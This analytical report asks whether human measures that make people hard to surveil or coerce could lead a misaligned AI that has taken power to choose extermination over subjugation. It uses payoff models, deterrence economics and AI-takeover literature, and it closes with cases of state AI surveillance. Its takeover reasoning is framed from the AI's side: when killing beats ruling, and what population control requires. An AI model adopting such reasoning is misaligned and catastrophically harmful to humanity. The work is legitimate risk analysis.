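# Could Resistance to AI Control Make Extermination More Likely?

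## The argument and its terms

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize power from humanity and keep it. Most writing on the subject is about how likely this is and how to prevent it. A smaller body of work is about what would happen to people afterwards. The outcomes it describes range from a life much like the present one, but without any say over the future, to the death of everyone. This work can be used to argue that people who make themselves hard to watch, threaten or confine might give an AI that seizes power a reason to kill them.

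Suppose an AI runs a large share of the world's data centres and has enough robots to keep them powered and repaired. It needs to keep running to pursue its goal, whatever that is, and people could stop it by cutting the power or building a second AI with different aims. Suppose also that it can listen through nearly everyone's phone, freeze their money and switch off their electricity. If forty engineers start collecting chips for a rival system, the AI notices within the hour and can protect itself without killing anyone, by locking their accounts, cutting off their building's electricity and telling the neighbours why.

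In the second case, only the population is different. These people talk over encrypted radios, keep cash and six months of food, generate power on their roofs and do their computing on machines that never touch a network. The forty engineers could be in any of several million basements. To find them, the AI would have to keep searching basements while people hid from it. An engineered pandemic would require no search. The AI has the same goal and the same attitude to human life in both cases, but these preparations make the people harder to rule without making them much harder to kill.

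All of this is speculation about future systems, since no AI has ever ruled a population. Ryan Greenblatt, who has published some of the more detailed guesses about deaths from takeover, calls the topic "very speculative" in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research.

### Terms

A *misaligned AI* is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Greenblatt adds that no other human group controls it, which excludes an AI that obeys a dictator. *Takeover* means that misaligned AI seizes effectively all power from humans. Greenblatt does not count power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with people, provided the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. This exclusion matters because an AI might trade instead of taking over.

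*Subjugation* means keeping humans alive but without power, through surveillance, threats, confinement or manipulation. Its severity can vary widely. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates domination (an AI exercises illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people lose the ability to build decent lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes). Subjugation always involves disenfranchisement, but it could leave daily life largely intact. Bales points out that an AI might remove the human threat just by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do with individuals. An AI whose goals cover vast spans of time and space might treat even minor interference as a threat worth repressing.

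*Extermination* means deliberately killing all humans, or so many that the rest pose no threat. Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die in an AI takeover, and lists three broad causes of death: killing helps the AI take or keep power, industrial expansion destroys the conditions people need to live, or the AI actively wants people dead. This argument concerns only the first. Deaths from industrial expansion would not be deliberate, and they would occur regardless of how easy people were to watch.

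The *outside option* is what the AI gets if it attempts no takeover, for instance by cooperating or trading. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* compares conflict with bargaining, using a model from the study of wars between states. Two parties dispute a pot of resources. War gives each of them some chance of the whole pot, minus the losses from fighting, whereas a bargain gives each a guaranteed share and destroys nothing. For illustration, an AI that expects to win with probability 0.6, and to lose a fifth of the pot's value by fighting, values war at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 of the pot, so it does better to accept any reliable offer above 40 percent. Goldstein argues that AIs and humans would find such bargains unusually hard to strike, partly because neither side could easily measure AI capabilities, and partly because an AI that grows stronger every year will have less reason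 each year to honour old terms. In what follows, *deterrence* means making every form of takeover worth less to the AI than its outside option.

*Displacement* occurs when a defence against one kind of attack leads the attacker to choose another kind, as when a burglar finds the door locked and breaks a window. An *anti-control measure* is anything that makes people harder to monitor, coerce, confine or manipulate. Examples include encryption, cash, stored food and local electricity. *Reverse displacement* occurs when defences against subjugation lead the attacker to choose extermination instead.

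The more familiar worry is that good defences against killing, such as shelters and vaccines, might lead an AI to disempower people instead. Those defences would at least keep people alive, whereas reverse displacement would replace disempowerment with extermination, which most people would consider worse.

### The premises

With these terms the argument takes five lines.

1. A misaligned AI that has seized power, or is trying to, wants security from human interference.
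2. Subjugation and extermination would each provide that security.
3. The AI picks whichever of the two serves its goals better.
4. Some anti-control measures make subjugation worse for the AI by more than they make extermination worse.
5. So some anti-control measures switch the AI's choice from subjugation to extermination.

This is a reconstruction. No published work appears to put the five lines together, although several come close to one or two of them.

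The wish for security has the best support in the literature. Bales gives two reasons why an AI that seeks the means to achieve its goals might also seek power over people. It could make them work for it, and it could stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. The argument needs only the second reason. The first is a reason not to kill people, since an AI that depends on human labour loses it when the labourers die. Bales doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably, and if they don't, the rest of the argument does not apply. The sections that follow assume that they will and examine what follows.

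Neither subjugation nor extermination is certain to make an AI secure. Subjugation does so only if the AI can count on *credible submission*, meaning surrender that the victor can verify and expect to last. People who surrender and then rebel at the first power cut have not offered it. Extermination makes an AI less safe if it still needs human technicians to run its power stations. This report tests the claim about subjugation in the section on what control of a population requires, and the claim about extermination in the section on the cost of killing humanity.

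The premise about choice is worded as "serves its goals better" rather than "is cheaper" because an AI may not prefer the cheaper option. An AI that places even a slight value on human life, or that expects some other powerful party to reward it for sparing people, may choose to rule them even if killing them would cost less. The next section works out the choice for an AI that compares costs, and the section on the cost of killing covers when cost no longer determines the choice.

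Most of the dispute is about premise 4, which compares how much a measure hinders control with how much it hinders killing. Encryption hides a conspirator from surveillance but does nothing against a pathogen. A sealed shelter with its own air and food makes its occupants harder both to control and to kill. A vaccine programme does a lot against one method of killing but little against surveillance, so it hardly counts as an anti-control measure. The premise therefore has to be assessed separately for each measure, and a general claim that "resistance" raises or lowers the danger would miss these differences. The sections on control and on killing each cover one side of the comparison.

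The last line follows from the other four only under further conditions. The AI must initially prefer subjugation to extermination, and the measure must remove that preference entirely. If ruling was far more attractive than killing, making ruling modestly harder does not change the AI's choice. Extermination must also remain better for the AI than its outside option, since otherwise the measure deters the takeover. The argument's conclusion therefore depends on how often blocking one option leads to the worse one, rather than to no change or no attack. Two sections cover human evidence on this question, one on mass killings by governments that could not monitor or control a population and the other on displacement research more generally. Another section covers whether the argument supports deliberately leaving subjugation possible as a safety valve. The last section before the report's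 conclusion applies the results to measures against surveillance and coercion.

### Where the pieces appear in print

The nearest thing to premise 4 is in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humanity would destroy it, first because the AI has uses for the energy in the biosphere and the sun. His second reason is that a humanity capable of building one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. In the footnote, he adds that killing people sounds much easier than building monitoring pervasive enough to catch every such attempt while the humans try to subvert it. Soares therefore counts human subversion among the things that make monitoring unattractive. He does not ask whether less subversion would make people safer, and on his view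 it would hardly matter, because an indifferent AI would kill them for resources anyway.

In a comment under the same essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says the point depends on how strong the AI is. He thinks a takeover has roughly even odds of involving billions of deaths, partly because weak AI systems may find it hard to be sure that humans are no threat without killing them. Such systems might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. For a very powerful AI, he considers the whole matter negligible. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to below one in a billion.

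Greenblatt similarly writes that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger fraction of people, because they would otherwise have a harder time securing a very high chance of takeover. He also suggests that an AI that has won only partial power could improve its odds of keeping it by exterminating most people. But he notes that sparing people might help the AI keep human allies during a transition.

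Christiano and Greenblatt are discussing weak AIs, not resistance measures such as encryption or stored food. But strength in a conflict is relative, so a population that is harder to control presents an AI with much the same problem as being weaker would. Their remarks therefore apply, at least in part, to resistant populations. The comparison is imperfect because a weaker AI is usually worse at both killing and ruling, while some anti-control measures only make ruling harder.

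Some reactions to Greenblatt's estimates go further, arguing that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately. The struggle would then end either in the AI's defeat, before it gained a decisive advantage, or in extermination, with few stable outcomes in between. This is the boldest part of the argument, and it concerns open revolt during a takeover more than precautions taken years earlier. It also assumes an AI that has given people good reason to be desperate. An AI that left daily life tolerable might meet much less resistance, which would make the intermediate outcomes plausible again.

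The philosopher Bales argues that a very weak AI could not gain power over people, and a very strong one would have little to fear from their anger and little use for their work. An AI would have a motive to seek such power only in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, and Bales leaves open whether that zone exists. An AI might also pass through the zone and then leave people alone. Even inside it, he suggests, peaceful trade may serve an AI better than force, because humans would retaliate against an attack with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled. Goldstein, also a philosopher, likewise limits his analysis to a wide middle range of capability, because strategic models of conflict don't apply when one side is as overmatched as ants are when humans step on their hills.

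The middle range matters even more for reverse displacement. Anti-control measures can change an AI's choice only if they impose a burden it would notice, and a reply to Soares in the discussion of his essay suggests that the AI might soon stop noticing. The commenter estimates that several superintelligent police for every human would use few resources compared with the food humans eat, and less than a trillionth of the AI's total. If that is right, a hidden workshop would add almost nothing to an already trivial burden, and premise 4 would have no practical force against such an AI. But an AI that had only just seized power, with few robots and many hiding places still unsearched, would not have such police, so it might still notice the burden.

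## When resistance makes killing the cheaper choice

How large that burden must be to change the AI's choice depends on how good its other options are. A small model illustrates the arithmetic. It is not a published result, and its numbers are not based on data.

Suppose secure power over the world is worth 100 to the AI, and a failed attempt to get it is worth 0. The AI has three options:

- *Subjugation* is worth p_S × (100 + h) − m. Here p_S is the chance that ruling people gives the AI secure power, h is the extra value it gets from living humans, and m is the cost of monitoring them.
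- *Extermination* is worth 100 × p_K − k, where p_K is the chance that killing people gives the AI secure power, and k is what the killing costs it.
- The *outside option*, attempting no takeover, is worth U_0.

The AI takes whichever option is worth most. The next section covers what determines p_S and m, and the one after covers p_K, k and h.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar comparison in a 2025 essay on when an AI would go rogue, meaning seek power in ways nobody intended. In his framework, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option beats its best non-rogue option. The value of the rogue option depends on the chance of success, how much the AI wants the power, how much it dislikes what it must do to get there, and how much it dislikes failing. Carlsmith's example is an employee with a 50-50 chance of getting away with stealing $10 million. She might want the money and still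 not try, because she likes her job, objects to lying or fears being caught. Carlsmith needs only one rogue option to explain whether an AI goes rogue, but reverse displacement is about which rogue option is best, so the model here has two.

### A worked example

In the starting example, the population has made no preparations. The AI has a 90 percent chance of ruling it successfully, gets a little extra value from living humans (h = 2), and loses 5 points to monitoring, so subjugation is worth 0.9 × 102 − 5 = 86.8. Extermination would succeed 80 percent of the time and lose no points, so it is worth 80. The outside option is worth 60, so the AI chooses subjugation.

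People then adopt encryption, store food and generate their own power. The AI's chance of subjugating them falls to 75 percent and the payoff it loses to monitoring doubles to 10, which cuts the value of subjugation to 66.5. Extermination is still worth 80 because none of these measures makes people harder to kill, so the AI now exterminates them.

Suppose people also protect themselves against extermination, for instance with vaccines and sealed shelters, and p_K falls to 0.55. Extermination is then worth 55, and the AI goes back to subjugation, which is less likely to succeed than it was at the start. If further anti-control measures push p_S down to 0.65, subjugation is worth 56.3. Both forms of takeover are now worth less than the outside option, so the AI attempts neither.

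| Preparations | p_S | m | p_K | Subjugation | Extermination | Outside option | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 | 86.8 | 80 | 60 | Subjugation |
| Against control | 0.75 | 10 | 0.80 | 66.5 | 80 | 60 | Extermination |
| Against control and killing | 0.75 | 10 | 0.55 | 66.5 | 55 | 60 | Subjugation |
| Same, with stronger measures against control | 0.65 | 10 | 0.55 | 56.3 | 55 | 60 | No takeover |

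The dangerous period exists only because people took measures against control before protecting themselves against killing. If they had done the reverse, the AI would have preferred subjugation at every stage until it gave up on takeover altogether.

Modest resistance doesn't cause the switch either. If the monitoring cost stays at 5, p_S can fall from 0.90 to about 0.83 before extermination becomes the better choice for the AI. Until then, resistance helps people by making a successful takeover less likely without changing its form. Below that threshold, the AI switches to extermination and the outcome for people abruptly becomes much worse.

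The switch to extermination also depends on h and k, which the example sets low. After the first round of measures, extermination scores 13.5 points higher than subjugation. If the AI lost more than that by killing people, or if living humans were worth more than 20 to it instead of 2, it would keep ruling them.

Carlsmith's point about failure also applies here. The example values failure at 0, but people might delete a defeated AI and undo everything it had built. If failure were worth −100, extermination would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, no better than the outside option. The AI would still subjugate the unprepared population, since that would be worth 76.8, but it would have no reason to exterminate the prepared one.

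### The switching condition

Before any measures, subjugation is worth 6.8 points more to the AI than extermination, and extermination is worth 20 points more than the outside option. For reverse displacement to happen, the measures must put extermination ahead of subjugation while lowering the value of extermination by less than 20 points. The first round of measures meets both conditions because it lowers the value of subjugation by 20.3 points and leaves the value of extermination unchanged.

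Reverse displacement generally requires that extermination start as the AI's second-best option, behind subjugation, and stay better than the outside option. If the outside option is second best, an AI that gives up on subjugation won't attempt a takeover unless something has also made extermination more attractive.

Resistance is dangerous when ruling is only slightly better for the AI than killing, and both are much better than its outside option. It is not enough for killing to be easier than ruling, because an AI that finds killing much easier will probably exterminate an unprepared population too, in which case resistance changes nothing.

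### What people gain or lose

The first round of measures lowers the chance of a successful takeover from 90 percent to 80 percent, but a successful takeover now leads to extermination instead of subjugation. If extermination counts as a harm of 1 and subjugation as a harm of s, the expected harm is 0.9 × s before the measures and 0.8 after them. The measures therefore help only if s is greater than 0.8 / 0.9, which means subjugation would have to be more than about 89 percent as bad as extermination.

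People would disagree about whether s exceeds 0.89. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, and who expects an AI to leave daily life largely intact, would put it far lower, but it might be higher for someone concerned mainly with who controls the long-run future, since humanity loses that control either way. Greenblatt leans toward the second view in his notes for Redwood Research, writing that whether a takeover would kill 25 percent of people or 90 percent probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much, and that even a takeover without extinction would probably make the future much less good. On that view, reverse displacement makes a bad outcome only somewhat worse, and a 10-point drop in the chance of takeover could be worth it.

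### Displaced and deterred AIs

So far the example has a single AI whose outside option is worth 60, but people preparing years in advance wouldn't know which AI they would face. Suppose its outside option might instead be worth 82, perhaps because it expects to do well by trading with humans. This AI would also subjugate an unprepared population, because subjugation would be worth 86.8 to it. After the first round of measures, subjugation is worth 66.5 to it and extermination 80. It prefers its outside option to both, so it attempts no takeover.

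The same measures therefore *displace* the AI whose outside option is worth 60 and *deter* the one whose outside option is worth 82. Whether the measures are worthwhile depends on how likely each AI is. If subjugation is half as bad as extermination, each AI causes an expected harm of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 without the measures. With them, a displaced AI causes an expected harm of 0.8 and a deterred AI causes none. If a share d of possible AIs would be deterred, the expected harm with the measures is 0.8 × (1 − d), which is below 0.45 when d is more than about 44 percent. The required share rises to 72 percent if subjugation is only a quarter as bad as extermination, and falls to 16 percent if it is three-quarters as bad.

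Economists who study criminal law have long made the same distinction. Shavell (1989), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, points out that penalties deter some people from offending at all and also influence which offence the rest commit. Economists call the second effect *marginal deterrence*. If armed robbery carried the same sentence as murder, a robber would have less reason not to kill.

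The closest formal parallel to the AI's choice is the model in *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009), where each person chooses between no crime, a moderate crime and a severe crime. A softer penalty for the moderate crime draws some people away from the severe one but tempts others who would have committed no crime. Anti-control measures have the opposite effect because they make the moderate offence, subjugation, less rewarding. They discourage some AIs from attacking and push others towards the severe offence, extermination.

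Bond and Hagerty find that the balance depends on how much crime there already is. In their model, investigators have time to check only one of two potential offenders, so when both commit severe crimes, each has an even chance of escaping investigation. A crime wave can therefore sustain itself. During a crime wave, some reduction in the penalty for moderate crime always does more good than harm, but when crime is low, a reduction often does more harm than good, and the maximum penalty can be best for moderate crimes too. Several misaligned AIs attacking at once might stretch human defences in a similar way, making displacement a bigger concern relative to deterrence. The analogy is loose because anti-control measures mostly make an attack less likely to succeed, whereas Bond and Hagerty's offenders always get what they wanted and risk punishment afterwards.

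Work on marginal deterrence also covers the people a softer penalty fails to stop. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) study a setting in which authorities monitor every level of a harmful activity at the same rate. Bond and Hagerty note that even the best penalties in that setting typically leave some people doing harm that would have been easy to prevent. The equivalent here is an AI that subjugates a defenceless population when a little resistance would have deterred it.

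Much of this trade-off disappears if enforcers can target each offence separately. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (Shavell, 1991) contrasts effort aimed at a single offence with general effort, such as a police patrol that might catch many kinds of offender. Shavell's 1989 paper finds that milder acts should carry milder penalties only if enforcement is general, and that the best penalties are equal if effort is specific to each act. Similarly, in the table above, measures against killing reverse the switch to extermination without making people easier to rule.

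### How many AIs would be deterred?

In the example, the measures deter only AIs whose outside option is worth between 80 and 86.8. An AI with a better outside option would never have attacked, and one with a worse outside option switches to killing. If outside options were spread evenly from 0 to 86.8, the measures would deter about 8 percent of the AIs that would otherwise attack and cause the other 92 percent to switch to killing. That is far below the 44 percent deterrence needed. With these numbers, the measures do harm unless many AIs have outside options in the narrow range between 80 and 86.8.

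The result changes if killing is a poorer substitute for ruling. If p_K is 0.6 from the start, extermination is worth 60. The same measures leave subjugation worth 66.5, which is still more than extermination, so they displace no AI from subjugation to extermination. They deter every AI whose outside option is worth between 66.5 and 86.8, or about 23 percent of those that would otherwise attack. The remaining AIs still try to subjugate people, but succeed less often. A larger gap in value between ruling and killing thus makes displacement harder to trigger and widens the range of AIs that resistance can deter.

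There is some reason to think an AI's outside options could be valuable. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman 2010) argues that an AI unsure of defeating humanity has less motive for conflict than a very powerful one, because the motive depends on how the value of cooperation compares with the values of success and failure. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* disputes that agents with different values have a standing incentive to take over violently. The commenter points out that their own values differ from almost everyone else's, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered them.

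A reply suggests that this objection is aimed at a different premise, that some AIs could take over very easily and with a very high chance of success. No individual human could do that. Carlsmith explains that an AI that could take over easily by many different routes would have little to fear from failure and could probably find a route it didn't object to, so it would need only a slight preference for having the power. In the model, p_S and p_K would both be near 1, and only an outside option worth nearly 100 would keep such an AI from attacking.

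An AI's patience also has a large effect. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a threshold at which confronting humans becomes better for an AI than complying with them. The threshold depends on how much the AI discounts the future, how likely humans are to shut it down, and how much it would lose by confronting them.

In a simplified calculation, discounting strongly affects the value of compliance. Suppose an AI in secure power gets one unit of value a year forever, while a compliant AI gets the same but faces a 1 percent chance each year that people will shut it down. If the AI values next year's unit at 99 percent of this year's, compliance is worth about 50 on a scale where secure power is worth 100. If it values next year's unit at 90 percent, compliance is worth about 92. The first round of measures would displace the patient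 AI, while the impatient one would never have attempted a takeover. Greenblatt similarly expects impatient AIs to care less about taking over and to be more willing to accept deals from humans.

### What the model omits

The harm calculation ignores failed attempts. Greenblatt notes that these could also kill many people, and a failed extermination attempt would probably kill more than a failed subjugation attempt. Suppose a failed extermination is half as bad as a successful one, and a failed subjugation does no harm. A displaced AI then causes an expected harm of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the share of AIs that must be deterred rises from 44 percent to 50 percent. If every AI is displaced, the measures help only when subjugation is worse than death.

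The model also treats ruling and killing as alternatives, but an AI could do some of each. It might govern the cities and kill people in regions it can't monitor, or kill enough people to frighten the rest. Greenblatt's guesses fit a mixture better than an all-or-nothing choice. Setting aside cases where industrial expansion causes extinction, he guesses that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. If an AI combined ruling and killing, resistance would be less likely to lead to total extermination, but the danger could shift to those who resist. For example, going off the grid might make people safer if everyone did it, but put them in more danger if only a few did.

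An even bigger simplification is that the AI chooses only once. In practice it could try to rule people first and kill them only if that failed. Suppose a failed attempt at subjugation would still leave it a 60 percent chance of exterminating everyone. Trying subjugation first against the prepared population is then worth 66.5 + 0.25 × 60 = 81.5, slightly more than the 80 from immediate extermination.

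| Population | Ends in subjugation | Ends in extermination | Expected harm if subjugation is half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 90% | 6% | 0.51 |
| Prepared against control | 75% | 15% | 0.525 |

The measures would raise the expected harm from 0.45 to 0.80 if the AI had to choose once, but they barely change it if the AI can try ruling people before killing them. This second result holds only if the AI would still have at least a 54 percent chance of killing people after revealing its hostility. Below that, it does better to kill them at the outset. A conflict that began as an attempt at subjugation also might not stay limited. Goldstein argues that AIs and humans might fail to agree on limits such as sparing civilians or cities, because an AI may have no civilians or cities of its own to protect.

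An AI could also misjudge its chances. Goldstein expects AIs and humans to disagree often about who would win, because a war between them would be unprecedented and they might analyse the same information differently. The model's AI responds to what it believes about p_S, so measures it doesn't know about can neither push it towards killing nor deter it. If people hid all their preparations, the AI would believe it had a 90 percent chance of ruling them when it really had 75 percent. The preparations would lower its chance of success without prompting it to choose killing from the start. But the AI might discover them halfway through and turn to killing then. If people exaggerated their preparations, the AI might overestimate resistance and exterminate people it could easily have ruled.

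Finally, an AI that doesn't attempt a takeover this year may attempt one later. If it expects to become much stronger, waiting is part of its outside option. An AI with a 3 percent chance of being shut down each year has about an 86 percent chance of surviving five years. If takeover would then be certain to succeed, waiting is worth about 86, more than the 80 it could get by exterminating people now. The measures would have delayed the takeover by five years, and by then the AI might be strong enough to rule even a resistant population with little difficulty.

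## What control of a population requires and how resistance raises its cost

The model in the last section combined several tasks into one monitoring cost and one chance of success for subjugation. To rule people who would rather not obey it, an AI has to find them, learn what they are doing, make threats they believe, enforce compliance, stop them from regrouping after a defeat, and stop anyone from building a rival AI. It can finish some of these tasks, but it has to continue others for as long as it has subjects.

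The difference matters because extermination, if it works, happens only once. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes states with a similar choice. A state can deter an enemy by spending heavily on its military every year, or it can fight one war and, if it wins, stop spending. Powell finds that if both states are very patient and attacking first brings no advantage, at least one of them prefers war whenever war would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend on staying armed. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, it might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He apparently expected deterrence to work and worried only about paying for it indefinitely.

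An AI that values next year's resources at 99 percent of this year's would give up as many as 100 units now to avoid losing 1 unit a year forever. At 90 percent, it would give up only 10. Patient AIs, which are more likely to attempt a takeover, as discussed in the last section, therefore also have more reason to prefer the one-off option of extermination. Growth weakens this reason. If policing humans takes 5 percent of the AI's output in the first year, and that output doubles every year while the human population stays the same size, the share falls below 0.01 percent after nine years, so the burden is mostly in the early years.

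### The tasks of control

Phones, bank accounts and addresses already tie most people to a place, so an AI could find them mostly by keeping those records up to date. People who resist can break that link by carrying no phone and paying in cash. The AI would then have to search for them physically, and search again whenever they moved.

From the start, a ruler must keep devoting resources to learning what people are doing. Encryption hides what they say to each other, and staying off the network also hides who is talking to whom. According to Hossein Dabbagh's 2025 review of *Repression in the Digital Age*, the political scientist Anita Gohdes argues that online surveillance works only while people have enough internet access to make their plans online. (The section on mass killings covers her evidence on Syria.) An AI that cut off a rebellious city's internet would therefore stop the rebels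 from coordinating online but also lose its best way of watching them.

A threat that everyone believes seldom has to be carried out, but it gives people a reason to obey only if obeying makes them safer. Suppose the AI catches 90 percent of those who disobey and wrongly punishes 1 percent of those who obey. Obeying then lowers a person's risk of punishment by 89 percentage points. If people hide well enough that the AI catches only 30 percent, even after it widens its search and wrongly punishes 10 percent of those who obey, obeying lowers the risk by only 20 points. The punishment would then have to be more than four times as severe to give the same incentive. Mild punishments, such as freezing an account or cutting the power, also stop working on people who have stored food and home generators, which leaves the AI with violent ones.

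Enforcement requires robots or human police, and the human police must be monitored too. It takes resources continually, but the amount rises and falls with disobedience, so an AI that has made its threats believable needs few resources for it.

Preventing people from regrouping takes much less effort before they have met than afterwards. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) gives the example of a protest planned for Sunday that the authorities identify on Saturday from social media, metadata and face matching. The organisers know that the state has seen them, so the protest often never forms and the police rarely have to break it up. An AI would have to deal with groups that already exist if it couldn't observe people, and human wars suggest that ending armed opposition seems to take longer than beating an army. According to figures Powell cites, wars between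 states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, whereas 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. The comparison is rough, because many of those civil wars were not risings against a conqueror.

Stopping a rival AI is different from the other tasks because one failure might end the AI's rule. If 1,000 groups tried to build one over the years, and the AI had an independent 99.9 percent chance of stopping each group, it would have only a 37 percent chance of stopping them all. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, it would need about a 99.999 percent chance of stopping each one.

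Surveillance must be more intrusive when a rival project would be harder to tell apart from ordinary civilian activity. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares attempts to limit different weapons between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, because spies could see the hulls under construction and each ship took years to finish. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because a civilian factory could switch to making bombers and an ordinary young man could become a soldier.

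If building a dangerous rival AI requires an enormous data centre, the AI in control could seize the chip factories and big computing sites once, watch for new ones from outside, and ignore private conversations. Encryption, cash and stored food would then barely affect its security. If people could train a rival on scattered consumer hardware, the AI would need to know what was happening inside millions of homes. The argument about reverse displacement depends on something close to this second case. Nobody knows how small such a project could eventually be, and this may matter more than the population's politics or courage.

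### Why surrender is hard to prove

A defeated population might sincerely want to give up but have no way to convince the AI. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), calls this a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer some peaceful deal to fighting, but at least one will have a reason to break the deal later and can't bind itself not to. He gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is killed.

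Fearon's account of preventive war is closer to the case of an AI and its subjects. One side is weak now and will be stronger later. It can't promise to keep making modest demands once it is strong, so the other side may attack while it still has the advantage. In his model this happens when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning a war now and later, c is what war costs the declining side, and δ is how much the declining side values next year relative to this year. If a defeated population's chances would rise from 1 percent to 5 percent, and the AI values next year at 90 percent of this year, the AI attacks whenever war would cost it less than 3.5 years of undisputed control. The result is harsh partly because Fearon lets the rising side dictate terms once it has grown. Even so, a small change in a small probability can be enough. Powell adds that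 large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of commitment problem, and a rival superintelligence would be about as large and rapid a shift as anyone could devise.

Monitoring partly solves the problem. If the AI would notice a rebellion early enough to stop it, it doesn't need to trust anyone's promise. Coe and Vaynman make this point about arms agreements. But people who have submitted can't prove it if the AI can't monitor them.

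Iraq was in this position before the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

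But Saddam had good reason to obstruct inspections, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that the weaker side is complying, but not so much that the stronger side would rather use the information to attack. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two sides can't reach a deal.

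A population that opens itself to an AI to look harmless faces the same hazard, because the AI would learn who the leaders are and where the shelters and food stores are. In the model, openness would raise p_S, the chance that ruling works, but it could also raise p_K, the chance that killing works. The increase in p_K depends on how much secrecy still protects people. Disclosing hidden shelters could be fatal if they are the main thing keeping extermination from succeeding, but a map of people's homes would help the AI little if a pathogen could already reach nearly everyone.

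Narrower monitoring would help. For the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was banned, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. People might similarly let an AI count their chips without letting it read their messages or map their shelters. Fearon also mentions that a rising state can hand over some of the sources of its new strength to avoid a preventive attack. If people surrendered their advanced chips and the means to make them, a rebellion would be less dangerous to the AI, whatever they privately felt about its rule. But the missile treaty was a bargain between two powers that could each withdraw, and a defeated population would have no such leverage over how the AI used what it learned.

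### Kinds of resistance

Resistance makes people hard to rule in several ways, and these have different effects on how hard people are to kill.

| People are | Effect on subjugation | Effect on extermination |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to frighten | Harder | Almost none |
| Hard to persuade | Harder | None, unless the AI needs human help or needs to trick people |
| Hard to see | Harder | None for methods that need no targeting, but survivors are harder to find |
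| Hard to reach | Harder | Often harder too |
| Able to strike back | Harder | Harder, but the AI has more reason to remove the threat |

Being hard to frighten comes closest to making people harder to subjugate without making them harder to exterminate, since a pathogen kills brave people as easily as anyone else. Fearon notes that small nations, such as the Finns and the Chechens, sometimes fight wars they expect to lose in order to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. This makes sense if the stronger side's alternatives are to offer better terms or leave. But if its next-best alternative is extermination, the same reputation could lead it to kill them.

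Being hard to persuade also makes people harder to control without making them harder to kill, except early on, when an AI without many robots may need people to run a laboratory or ship a package. People who can't be persuaded to help then obstruct extermination as well as control.

Hiding doesn't stop a pathogen, as in the earlier example of the basements, but it does make extermination harder to complete and verify. The AI wants to be safe from whoever is left, and a few thousand hidden survivors with chips and technical knowledge might still worry it. Hiding probably hinders daily supervision more, because supervision has to cover everyone.

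Physical isolation supports the argument less well, for the reason already given about sealed shelters. Someone who stays off the internet in the middle of a city is hard to persuade or monitor, but not hard to kill.

The ability to strike back makes any attack less valuable to the AI, so the AI may prefer its outside option. However, this depends on whether the population's weapons would survive a surprise attack. In another of Fearon's models, no peaceful deal can hold if attacking first raises one side's chance of winning by more than both sides' combined losses from war. Weapons that an AI could disable by striking first might therefore make an attack more likely. An AI that chose to rule would also have to disarm its subjects first, whereas killing them would remove the weapons' users along with the threat.

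So premise 4, the claim that some measures hinder control more than they hinder killing, looks plausible for courage, scepticism and concealment, but it is much weaker for isolation and retaliation.

### How far AI has already cut the cost of control

Governments' current use of AI gives some evidence of whether it can do the surveillance tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), the report describes one consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. In China, one office with an AI assistant now does intelligence work on religious affairs that used to take many teams of analysts, and it produces thousands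 of investigations a month. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the Malian government went on to run its platform locally with other models.

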